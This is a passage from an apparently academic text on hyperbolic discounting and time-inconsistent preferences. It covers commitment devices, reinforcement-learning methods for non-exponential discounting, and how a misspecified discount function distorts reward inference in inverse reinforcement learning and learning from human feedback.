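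Strotz concluded that commitment is not more common because people also value keeping their options open, since they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities. In the gym example, suppose there is a one in twelve chance that the agent hurts its back before the session, so that exercising gives a reward of −40 instead of −16. A commitment with no way out is then worth nothing at the start, because the risk of having to exercise while injured cancels the whole gain. With the fine of 2, an injured agent can pay the fine and go home, and the contract is still worth 0.75. A penalty can therefore be better than an unbreakable commitment, provided it is large enough to prevent ordinary backsliding and small enough to pay in an emergency.

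An agent that cannot commit to a plan has to allow for what its later selves will choose. Strotz argued that it should replace its true discount function with an exponential one that has the same discount rate at the present moment. For the hyperbola fitted to Thaler's answers in the previous section, with $k = 0.194$ per month, the agent would become consistent by applying its highest discount rate at every delay, which would reduce the weight on a reward a year away from 0.30 to about 0.10.

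This result depends on Strotz's restrictive assumption that each self decides how to spread a fixed amount of consumption over a very short interval, but not how much to leave for later. In the game, each self faces the more natural problem of choosing how much to consume and how much to pass on. Strotz acknowledged that this problem seemed more complex and that his work on it was unfinished.

### Acting for someone else

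A machine that acts for a person with shifting preferences needs one of these standards or a mixture of them. Suppose first that the machine controls every step and can both buy the membership and get the person to the session.

A resolute machine follows the judgement the person held on the day it was switched on. It gets the result the person wanted then without needing a contract, but it overrides any later objection. The start date may also be arbitrary. If someone restarted the machine just after it had bought the membership, it would let the person go home. A designer would need a reason for treating one date as special, such as Strotz's greater trust in decisions made well in advance. In the gym example, that reason supports exercising, because at every step before the session the person wants to exercise when it comes, and one step after it they have the reward of 30. The person objects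 only at the session, but that is also when they bear the penalty of 16.

At each step, a naive machine does what the person would choose at that moment, so it seems the most deferential. But its choices rest on a false forecast and can produce a result the person never wanted, such as an unused membership. One practical advantage is that it only needs information about how the person discounts now.

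A sophisticated machine needs accurate predictions of how the person will discount at every later step, as Lattimore and Hutter point out for agents in general. If it wrongly predicts that someone will skip the gym, it denies them a membership they would have used. When its predictions are right, it leaves each self in control of its own step and avoids pointless purchases. But it gives up plans that the person values, including the one worth 1 at the start. Lattimore and Hutter call the equilibrium policy "arguably rational" but say it is not always clear that an agent should follow it.

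In many cases the machine controls only the first step. If it can buy the membership but cannot make the person exercise, it cannot carry out the resolute plan, and trying to do so will produce the naive result. It should then either not buy, or ask the person whether they want a contract with a fine. Asking lets the person decide whether to bind themselves, which seems better than building the answer into the machine's discount function. But the person answers before the session, so the machine still favors an earlier self. It also has to know what the person values, but someone who never joins a gym may be sophisticated or may not care about exercise (a later section discusses this problem).

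## Hyperbolic discounting built from exponential parts

Hyperbolic weights can arise without shifting preferences. An agent that cares equally about rewards at all times may still give later ones hyperbolic weights because it does not know how likely it is to survive to collect them.

Suppose a process continues after each step with a fixed probability, which an agent thinks is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. For the agent, the chance that the process is still running is 0.7 after one step and (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53 after two, so the first step multiplies the chance by 0.7 and the second by about 0.76. The factors for later steps approach 0.9, because a process that has lasted a long time probably has the higher continuation probability. The discount rate therefore falls with delay, even though the true risk at each step is constant.

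### Averaging over an unknown hazard

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, credit the general result to Peter Sozou, who published it in 1998. In continuous time, the risk is a hazard rate λ: the chance that the agent dies in a short interval is λ times the length of the interval. If λ is known and constant, the agent survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is exponential discounting with $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. Now suppose that the agent does not know λ, and that its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, so that small hazards are more likely than large ones. Its chance of surviving to time $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over these beliefs:

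$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty \tfrac{1}{k}\, e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k + t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

This is the hyperbolic discount function, where $k$ is the average hazard. The hyperbola fitted to Thaler's answers has $k = 0.194$ per month, so it would suit someone who expected a hazard of that size on average but was very unsure of it.

Other beliefs about the hazard give other curves. For example, if every hazard between 0 and $k$ is equally likely, the weight is $(1-e^{-kt})/(kt)$. One argument for declining discount rates on public projects, covered in a later section, applies the same kind of averaging to uncertain interest rates.

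The result extends from single rewards to whole policies. Suppose each run of a task has its own hazard, drawn from Sozou's distribution and hidden from the agent. Fedus and colleagues show that a policy's expected undiscounted total reward then equals its hyperbolically discounted total reward in the same task without hazards. A designer can therefore prepare an agent for a world with unknown risks by training it with hyperbolic weights in a safe simulator.

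### What surviving reveals

An agent that is still alive at time $s$ has learned something about the hazard. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply its original belief in each λ by $e^{-\lambda s}$, the probability of surviving that long under that hazard. The new belief is again exponential, but its mean has fallen from $k$ to

$$\frac{k}{1+ks}.$$

The agent should use this number in place of $k$ from then on. A reward due $t$ later gets the weight

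$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{k}{1+ks}\,t} = \frac{1+ks}{1+k(s+t)} = \frac{S(s+t)}{S(s)}.$$

These weights are the original ones multiplied by $1+ks$, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition, and the agent keeps to its plans.

In the choice between \$100 on day 30 and \$110 on day 31, an agent with $k = 1$ per day plans to wait. If it survives to day 30, its $k$ falls to 1/31. A reward one day away then has a weight of 31/32, so the \$110 is worth \$106.56 and the agent still waits. The agent that took the \$100 reset its curve to $k = 1$ on day 30, ignoring the evidence from thirty days of survival. Without that reset, plans stay consistent for any initial belief about the hazard, because the updated weights are always $S(s+t)/S(s)$.

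*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) derives the update for a wider family, in which beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$. The survival curve is $(1+t/\beta_0)^{-\alpha_0}$, and the expected hazard after surviving to time $t$ is $\alpha_0/(\beta_0+t)$. Sozou's case has $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\beta_0 = 1/k$.

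This limits how much human behaviour an unknown hazard can justify. In a similar example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger promises a choice between \$1 million and \$1.1 million a day later. It makes sense to take the million if it is due today but the larger sum if both are a year away, because a promise that has lasted a year will probably last another day. But someone who chose the larger sum and then demanded the million when the year was up would be ignoring the stranger's good record. Taking the million would be reasonable if a different stranger made the offer that day, because the risk would again be unknown. Sozou's argument therefore fits experiments that compare near and distant choices on the same day, but not cases where people abandon a plan even though the risk has only fallen.

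### Learning with many discount factors

Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following some policy. The algorithms learn these values through the Bellman equation, which fails for sliding hyperbolic weights. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by learning exponential values and combining them. Substituting $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$ into Sozou's average gives

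$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, d\gamma, \qquad w(\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{k}\,\gamma^{1/k-1}.$$

With $k = 1$, the function $w$ equals 1 everywhere, so the hyperbola is the plain average of all exponential curves with factors between 0 and 1. Because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, the hyperbolic Q-value of a policy is the same average of its exponential Q-values. The method has four steps:

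1. Choose a finite list of discount factors $\gamma_i$, most of them close to 1, with a largest value at which learning is still stable.
2. Train one neural network to estimate a separate set of Q-values for each factor. The sets share most of the network, and each learns from its own Bellman equation.
3. For each action, compute $\sum_i (\gamma_{i+1}-\gamma_i)\,w(\gamma_i)\,Q^{\gamma_i}(s,a)$, which approximates the integral by a sum of rectangles.
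4. Take the action with the highest total.

The accuracy of the approximation depends heavily on the choice of factors. With $k = 1$ and the factors 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the approximate weight is 0.375 after one step, where the hyperbola gives 0.5. After ten steps it is 0.014 instead of 0.091, because only factors near 1 contribute much at long delays. In a small grid task with three hyperbolic test cases, Moghimi and colleagues found that three well-placed factors gave the right plan in one case, six factors in two cases, and ten factors in all three.

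The averaging is also valid only if all the Q-values describe the same policy. Standard Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy for each discount factor. If these policies differ, the average mixes their values and may not be the value of any one of them.

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and ends in a reward of $i$, and the agent faces an unknown hazard along the way. With $k = 0.05$, the true value of a path is $i/(1+0.05\,i^2)$, so the fourth and fifth paths tie for best at 2.22. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 also picks the fourth, but it misjudges the longer paths. For example, it values the tenth path, which gives a reward of 10 after 100 steps, at 0.80 instead of 1.67.

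When given the correct distribution of hazards, the hyperbolic agent had a mean squared error of 0.002 over all paths, while agents with a single γ had errors from 0.566 to 2.809. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 when $k$ was twice the true value and to 0.814 when $k$ was half the true value, which is worse than the best exponential agent. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent had an error of 0.235 and the best exponential agent 0.266. So the advantage is large only if the designer's guess about the hazard is good.

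They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and ran it on 19 randomly chosen games. It beat the original Rainbow on 14 of them. To find out why, they built another version that learned Q-values for many discount factors but chose its actions using only one. This exponential version did nearly as well as the hyperbolic one, and the difference was not significant.

Hyperbolic choice therefore did not cause the improvement. Fedus and colleagues attribute it to learning over many horizons, an auxiliary task whose extra predictions train the shared part of the network to represent the game better. Adding the task to C51, a simpler agent than Rainbow, improved performance in 9 of 10 games. The task combined poorly with the Rainbow component that replays surprising experiences more often, and the combination did worse in 4 of 10 games. Atari is also a weak test of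 hyperbolic discounting, because the games contain little of the unknown risk that would justify it.

### The missing clock

Schultheis and colleagues object that the method produces a fixed policy, even though an agent with hyperbolic weights needs one that changes over time. Moghimi and colleagues add that such an agent pursues an objective that resets at every step, so its behaviour may not be optimal for any single objective.

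In Pathworld this makes no difference, because the agent chooses only once, at the start. It matters at the fork from the previous section, where an agent with $k = 1$ arrives after two steps and can take 2 at once or 3 one step later. An agent that has updated on its survival uses $k = 1/3$, values the 3 at 2.25 and waits. The agent of Fedus and colleagues still uses $k = 1$, values the 3 at 1.5 and takes the 2. If the weights come from an unknown hazard, taking the 2 is a mistake, because waiting yields more on average.

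If the weights are instead a sliding preference, the agent behaves as a naive agent would, and a researcher who wants to imitate human backsliding may want this behavior. The critics say that a fixed policy cannot capture preference reversals, but they count any change of action over time as a reversal, even if the agent planned it from the beginning. If a reversal is a change in how an agent ranks two rewards with fixed dates, the agent of Fedus and colleagues does reverse its preferences and the critics' own agents never do.

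Moghimi and colleagues repair the method by giving the network the current time step and letting the weights on the Q-values change. If $w_i$ is the initial weight on factor $\gamma_i$, its weight at step $t$ is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j^t}.$$

This has the same form as the Bayesian update on survival, with $\gamma_i^t$ as the chance of surviving $t$ steps under factor $\gamma_i$. If the factors are 0.5 and 0.9 with equal initial weights, the weight on 0.9 rises to 95% after five steps. The agent becomes more patient as the episode goes on, by exactly the amount needed to keep its original plan.

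They compared this agent with several others on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. All the hyperbolic agents used ten factors and $k = 0.05$. Training lasted 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount.

| Agent compared with the time-consistent one | Is told the time step | Games the time-consistent agent won | Its median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, curve reset at every step | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
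| Hyperbolic, curve reset at every step | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Learns ten horizons, acts on the largest γ | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The mean improvement over the resetting agent was 39.9%, but it fell to 15.7% when that agent also received the time step. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from access to the time step, though the remaining difference suggests that updating the weights also helps.

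The experiment gives less support to hyperbolic discounting itself, because neither exponential agent had access to the time step. An exponential agent with that information might have scored as well. The scores also count clipped rewards, a common simplification in training, rather than the games' own points.

### A control equation for any survival curve

Schultheis and colleagues start from the survival curve and work in continuous time. Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the action and $f(x,u)$ the rate at which the state changes. The hazard at time $t$ is $\alpha(t) = -S'(t)/S(t)$. In a short interval Δ, the agent collects a reward of $R(x,u)\Delta$ and survives with probability $1-\alpha(t)\Delta$. If $V(x,t)$ is the best expected total from then on, given that the agent is still alive, then

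$$V(x,t) = \max_u \big\{ R(x,u)\,\Delta + (1-\alpha(t)\Delta)\,V(x+f\Delta,\; t+\Delta) \big\}.$$

For small Δ, the value on the right is approximately $V + V_x f\Delta + V_t\Delta$, where $V_x$ and $V_t$ are the rates at which $V$ changes with the state and with time. Subtracting $V$ from both sides and dividing by Δ leaves

$$\alpha(t)\,V = \max_u \big\{ R(x,u) + V_t + V_x f(x,u) \big\}.$$

Random noise in the state's movement adds a term with the second derivative of $V$. The resulting equation is a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. Under exponential discounting, α is constant, so if the rewards and dynamics do not depend on time, $V_t$ is zero and the agent needs only one value per state. With Sozou's curve, $\alpha(t) = k/(1+kt)$, and the value of a state rises as the agent survives and becomes more confident that it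 is safe.

To solve the equation, Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to represent $V(x,t)$. They pick states and times at random, calculate both sides of the equation and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

They tried this on two simulated problems. In the first, the agent earns a steady income and can spend it for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. The expected hazard falls over time as $3/(1+t)$. The agent spends at first, when it may not survive to collect the interest, and starts investing once it has survived for a while. In the second, the agent moves along a line with a modest reward nearby on the right and a larger one far to the left. It collects the modest reward first and later sets off for the larger one. An exponential agent keeps the same policy throughout both problems. Both problems are small and have known dynamics, and the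 experiments do not compare the method's performance with other algorithms.

### Choosing actions without a value function

Ko and Huh avoid the Bellman equation altogether, so their method also works for discount functions that fail the multiplicative test. It relies on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition for optimal control from the 1950s and 1960s. Let $p$ be the amount by which the total discounted reward would rise if the current state were slightly higher. The principle requires the action to maximise

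$$H = R(x,u) + p\,f(x,u),$$

which adds the immediate reward to the value of the change that the action makes in the state. (There is a further term if the action affects the noise.) An agent that knows $p$ can choose its action without knowing the value of any state.

The algorithm first trains a rough policy by simulating many runs and adjusting it to increase their discounted reward. Then, for a given state and date, it simulates new runs from that point under the rough policy, with the discount weights counted from that date. It works backwards through each simulation to find how the total discounted reward depends on the starting state, and averages the results to estimate $p$. Finally, it searches for the action that maximises $H$.

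Ko and Huh tested it on three problems with known solutions so they could measure how far each method's actions were from the correct ones. Errors can be compared only within a row.

| Discount weights | Problem | Error of the full method | Error of its rough policy | Lowest error among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival curve with gamma beliefs | Steering towards a target | 0.015–0.030 | 0.038–0.062 | 0.195–0.223 |
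| Sliding hyperbola | How much to consume while investing savings | 0.003 | 0.232 | 0.064 |
| Hyperbola with $k$ that varies by date | Using up a resource | 0.006–0.007 | 0.108–0.131 | 0.242–0.267 |

The comparison with the rough policy shows that the final search for an action accounts for much of the accuracy. The comparison with other methods is less fair, because one of them, a standard algorithm called PPO, learns only from experience, whereas Ko and Huh's algorithm can calculate exactly how a small change in the state affects each simulated run.

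For the survival curve, the algorithm searches for the optimal policy. For the other two kinds of weights, no policy is best from every date, so it searches for an equilibrium between the agent's successive selves, which a sophisticated agent would follow.

### What each method gives up

The four methods answer different questions, and none keeps all the conveniences of exponential discounting.

| Method | Policy it aims for | What it adds | Main restrictions |
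|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | Naive | One set of Q-values per discount factor | Tasks that end |
| Moghimi and colleagues | Resolute | The same, plus the time step in the state; the policy depends on the date | Finite horizon, or weights that eventually become exponential |
| Schultheis and colleagues | Resolute | A value for every state at every time | Known dynamics, a finite set of actions, and a steeper curve than Sozou's if the task never ends |
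| Ko and Huh | Optimal or sophisticated, depending on the weights | Fresh simulations for each decision | Finite horizon and a simulator that the algorithm can differentiate |

The extra computation is often small. Moghimi and colleagues report that learning ten horizons took less than 5% longer than learning one, and Ko and Huh report under 0.02 seconds per decision in their basic setting. The requirements on the task are harder to avoid. Some limit its length, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity. With $k = 1$, a reward of 1 per step is worth about 7.5 over the first thousand steps and 14.4 over the first million.

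Sozou's agent will certainly die, yet its expected lifetime is infinite because it gives too much probability to hazards close to zero. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the value is finite if rewards have an upper limit and $\alpha_0 > 1$, which makes such hazards less likely. They also state that the value is infinite if rewards have a lower limit and $\alpha_0 \le 1$, but their proof works only if that limit is positive. For example, if every reward is zero, the value is zero under any weights.

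Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the per-step discount factor, so that the curve is hyperbolic at first and exponential afterwards. With $k = 0.05$ and a cap of 0.999, the curve becomes exponential after about 980 steps, and later rewards carry about a fifth of the total weight. Raising the cap to 0.9999 would increase the total weight by nearly half, and all of the increase would go to rewards more than 980 steps away. The designer therefore has to choose the cap by deciding how much the distant future counts, because the hyperbolic curve does not determine it.

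## Inferring human preferences with the wrong discount function

The methods described so far compute what an agent should do from known rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program instead observes what someone does and infers rewards that would explain it. Any rewards that lead to good imitation will do if the aim is only to imitate the person, but finding out what the person wants requires inferring the right ones.

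The learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that predicts what a person with given rewards would do. It then looks for rewards under which the model predicts the behaviour it has observed. The simplest model assumes that people always act optimally. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. In state $s$, the person takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

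where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's Q-value under the optimal policy. A higher β means that the person picks the best action more reliably.

Since $Q$ is a discounted sum, each of these models contains a discount function. Someone who turns down a benefit that would arrive next year may not want it much, or may want it but discount heavily. The choice fits both explanations, so which one the learner infers depends on what it assumes about discounting. Skalse and Abate report that most IRL research assumes exponential discounting.

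### An unused gym membership

In the gym example, the naive agent, which discounts by $1/(1+t)$, receives a reward of −1 for joining the gym and then goes home instead of exercising.

Suppose the learner is given that going home is worth 0 and models the person as acting optimally with a constant γ. The person went home after joining, so the learner infers that exercising was worth no more than 0 at that point. Joining is then worth its own reward $r$ plus γ × 0, or $r$. Because the person chose to join rather than go straight home for 0, the learner infers that $r$ is at least 0, although the true reward is −1. Changing γ cannot correct the error because γ is multiplied by 0.

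Allowing for random mistakes does not help if the person regularly joins a gym and then goes home instead of using it. With β = 1, a Boltzmann version of the naive agent joins 73% of the time and, after joining, goes home 73% of the time. A Boltzmann learner that knows β but assumes a constant γ infers that joining has a reward of +1. A machine that acted on this inference would sign the person up for gyms they usually would not use.

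A learner with the right model can do much better. Suppose it knows that the agent is naive and hyperbolic, that β = 1 and that joining has a reward of −1. If $e$ is the reward for exercising and $b$ is the later benefit, the same percentages give two equations:

$$e + \tfrac{b}{2} = -1, \qquad -1 + \tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{b}{3} = 1.$$

The only solution is $e = -16$ and $b = 30$, which are the true rewards.

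### What behaviour leaves open

This worked because the learner already knew the rewards for joining and going home. Without that knowledge, even the correct model and unlimited data are not enough to determine the rewards. A Boltzmann agent's choice depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so adding the same amount to all those values does not change how the agent behaves.

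Under exponential discounting, potential shaping makes the inferred reward function ambiguous. Potential shaping assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with 0 for the end of the task, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on arriving in $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ one step later, and these cancel after discounting. The total changes only by $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. The new rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order as the old ones, and the ambiguity is harmless as long as $\gamma$ stays the same.

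Skalse and Abate generalise this to other discount functions. For naive and sophisticated agents in episodic tasks, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann behaviour if and only if

$$Q_2(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

for some function Φ, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the values that the agent in question assigns to its actions. There is no simple formula for the new rewards, because the Bellman equation fails, but one can construct them by working backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave the exact ambiguity for resolute agents open.

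The table gives an alternative set of rewards for the gym. The naive agent behaves in exactly the same way under both sets.

| | True rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| **Values with weights 1/(1+t)** | | |
| Joining and exercising, from the start | 1 | 1 |
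| Joining and going home, from the start | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising minus going home, at the session | −1 | −1 |
| **Value with γ = 0.9** | | |
| Joining and exercising, from the start | 8.9 | −7.1 |

The last row shows the danger of inferring the wrong rewards. Suppose a designer regards present bias as a mistake and wants a machine to plan for this person with γ = 0.9. The machine should get the person to join and exercise under the true rewards, but keep them away from the gym under the alternative rewards. Observing the person for longer won't help the learner tell which rewards are correct, because the person's behaviour fits both equally well.

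Skalse and Abate prove two general results. In both, the learner knows exactly how the person discounts, but the inferred rewards are then used with a different discount function. The first result is that if the two functions differ at any delay the task allows, there is an environment in which, whatever the true rewards are, other rewards explain the behaviour equally well but lead to a different policy under the second function. The second result is that if the functions already differ at the first step of delay, this happens in every episodic environment where the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching some state before the episode ends. Nearly all environments meet that condition.

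The proof of the second result adds an amount $x$ to the reward for entering a state and subtracts $x/d(1)$ from the reward for whatever the agent does next. The table uses $x = 20$ and $d(1) = 1/2$, so joining gains 20 and both of the actions that follow lose 40. This pair would not mislead a planner with γ = 0.5, because exponential and hyperbolic discounting both give a one-step delay a weight of 1/2. But at two steps the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4, so by the first result some other environment would mislead that planner.

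Skalse and Abate also state the second result for resolute agents, but they prove it for these agents only by analogy. The analogy seems to fail. A resolute agent that enters the state at step 1 and leaves at step 2 weights those steps by 1/2 and 1/3. The gain of 20 is worth 10 and the loss of 40 is worth 13.3, so they no longer cancel.

More observations of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, but other information might. For example, a learner with the information that going home is equally pleasant for members and non-members can rule out the alternative rewards in the table.

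### A false assumption about discounting

In those results, the learner's model of the person is correct. The learner that inferred that joining was pleasant had a different problem, called misspecification, meaning that its model of the person was false.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which false assumptions are harmless. A Boltzmann learner can be wrong about β, because this only rescales the rewards. More generally, it always infers rewards with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least sometimes and most often takes those that are optimal under the assumed γ. The gym agent doesn't meet this condition, because it usually goes home after joining, when exercising is the best action under γ = 0.9 and the true rewards.

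The same paper proves that the standard models cannot guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong γ. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would still give nearly correct results, but left this for later work. They also argue that, as an exception, γ does not affect which policies are optimal if only one transition has a non-zero reward. This is true in a deterministic environment but can fail if chance is involved. An agent that can reach the reward in one step with probability 1/2, or in ten steps for certain, should take the fast route if γ is below about 0.926 and the slow one if it is higher.

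*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) returns to small errors, measuring the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the learner's γ is wrong, however slightly, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

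For example, suppose a person has γ = 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. Adding a reward of 1,000 for entering a room and a loss of 1,020.4 for leaving it one step later doesn't change the behaviour the learner predicts, because the two cancel at 0.98. The learner may therefore include both in the rewards it infers. At 0.99 they add up to −10.2. If the person's real rewards are around 1, a planner that used the inferred rewards with the correct γ would avoid the room almost regardless of the real rewards it gave up. A smaller error in γ would have the same effect if the added reward and loss were larger.

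This is a worst case, and a learner that favors small or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer a gain of 1,000 and a matching loss. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true rewards are still included. The presumption about small errors may therefore hold for many practical learners, but not in general.

They also prove that slight errors in the observed choice frequencies can be just as damaging. With β = 1, someone who values one option 0.001 more than another chooses it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. Confusing the two counts as the largest possible error, although neither person cares much which option they get. The distance measure ignores how strong preferences are, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

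Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar distance result holds for hyperbolic discounting. The gym example shows that a learner can make a serious error if it assumes exponential discounting when the person discounts hyperbolically, but it does not show how often such errors would occur.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

One way to address errors caused by a false model of people is to improve the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that infers people's preferences and biases together. They were concerned about people such as someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that treats all departures from optimal behaviour as random noise may predict this person's actions well and still be wrong about what they value.

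Their learner allows for agents that do not discount and for naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. It starts with a range of possible values for the agent's preferences, discounting parameter $k$, noise level and beliefs about the world, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain what the agent did.

In one of their examples, a walker in a small simulated town sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the donut shop is closer to the starting point, so this is a strange route for someone who only wants a donut. The learner concludes that the walker is either very erratic or naive. If naive, the walker must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist a nearby donut. A second walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated agent would. If the learner is unsure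 what this walker knows, another possible explanation is that the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

When a walker chose donuts in two episodes and the café in one, the learner that modeled time inconsistency assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. This is not much better than even, but it rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed one of the episodes to noise.

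They also showed 120 people earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain the first two walks. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. People therefore find this kind of reasoning natural, but because the walkers were fictional, the experiment could not test whether such reasoning identifies real people's true preferences.

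Chan, Critch and Dragan tested IRL with many models of human behaviour from psychology. They found that false models could lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An early version of Chan, Critch and Dragan's work is titled *Irrationality can help reward inference*.

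The gym example shows how irrationality could help a learner infer preferences. Suppose the learner is given that joining costs 1 and the benefit of exercise is 30, and has to infer how unpleasant exercising is. If a naive hyperbolic person who makes no random mistakes joins and then goes home, the cost of exercising must be between 15 and 18, because they would have exercised if it were lower and would not have joined if it were higher. If an exponential person with γ = 0.9 joins and exercises, the learner can infer only that the cost is at most 25.9. The hyperbolic person's behavior narrows the cost more, but only if the learner uses the correct discount function.

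The preferences of someone who never joins are harder to infer. They may have no interest in exercise, or they may be sophisticated and expect to go home instead of exercising. Offering them the contract with a fine of 2 would distinguish the two cases, because the sophisticated agent described earlier would pay for it and someone with no interest in exercise would not. Demand for commitment is therefore evidence about preferences as well as self-control.

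Skalse and Abate report an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann for learners that try to discover people's biases without a list of candidates. If a learner infers the rewards and the behavioural model from the same data and favours the simplest combination, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the data. For instance, the learner could conclude that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Evans and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a few kinds of agent, so their conclusions depend on that choice.

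Schultheis and colleagues instead hold the rewards fixed and infer the discount function from the moments when someone switches from one action to another, such as from spending to investing. The two actions should have equal value at the moment of a switch, so the method looks for discount parameters that make the values as close as possible at every observed switch. Each switch gives one equation, and the survival curve has two parameters, so the method needs switches from different situations.

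They tested it on the two simulated problems from the previous section, with noise added to the switching times. The best-fitting parameters were close to the true ones. They used no human data, and their method assumes that people follow the optimal policy for their survival curve. Such people never abandon a plan, so the method would infer the wrong preferences from the gym agent's behavior.

An experimenter could use a method like this to measure how someone discounts when the rewards are known, then give the result to an IRL learner. But as the experiments on money and effort showed, people may discount payments and unpleasant work differently, so a discount function measured with payments might be the wrong one for inferring what they think of the gym.

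### Asking people to compare outcomes

In learning from human feedback, a rater says which of two records of behaviour is better, and the learner infers rewards from many such comparisons. Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data, and these comparisons have a clear advantage as one such source. A rater can prefer the record in which someone joins and exercises without having to exercise, so the temptation to go home does not directly affect the answer.

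The rater still has to weigh early costs against later benefits. A rater who discounts hyperbolically from the start of each record, or who weights every step equally, prefers joining and exercising to joining and going home. But a rater who imagines standing at the gym door prefers going home. Short clips could have a similar effect, because if a clip ends just after the exercise, the rater sees the cost of 16 but not the benefit.

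The learner also needs a model of the rater. Suppose the rater uses hyperbolic weights from the start of each record, but the learner assumes equal weights. It could then fit the comparisons by giving exercise a reward of −8 and the benefit a reward of 10, the amounts each contributed to the rater's judgement. When the learner advises someone who is already a member, it adds −8 and 10, gets 2 and recommends exercising. The rater would value the same record at −16 + 15 = −1 and recommend going home. The learner's advice may well be better, but it results from a modelling error, not from a decision by the rater or the designer.

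Comparisons do not automatically remove the ambiguity in the table either. Both sets of rewards give the same hyperbolic value to every complete record that begins before joining, so this rater's answers about these records would fit both. A comparison between different starting points could distinguish the two sets. Under the true rewards, a member who goes home is as well off from then on as a non-member who goes home, but under the alternative rewards the member is worse off by 40. People can't reveal this preference through their actions, because they can't choose whether to start as a member, but a rater can answer a question about it.

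A designer could tell raters to give every moment equal weight, or to judge as they would if asked well in advance. This would make the assumption about time explicit, and the learner could use the same weights. But if the raters follow the instruction, their answers reflect how the designer weighs the present against the future rather than how they do themselves.

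## Combining people who discount at different rates

A machine may have to act for several people, such as a household or a city, who may discount at different rates. Even if each of them is time consistent, the group can break its own plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple who decide by adding up their utilities. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and Patience has 0.8. A benefit worth 10 to each of them today scores 20, while one worth 15 to each tomorrow scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both benefits come a day later, the scores are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. Once that day passes, the scores are 20 and 19.5 again, and they switch to the 10.

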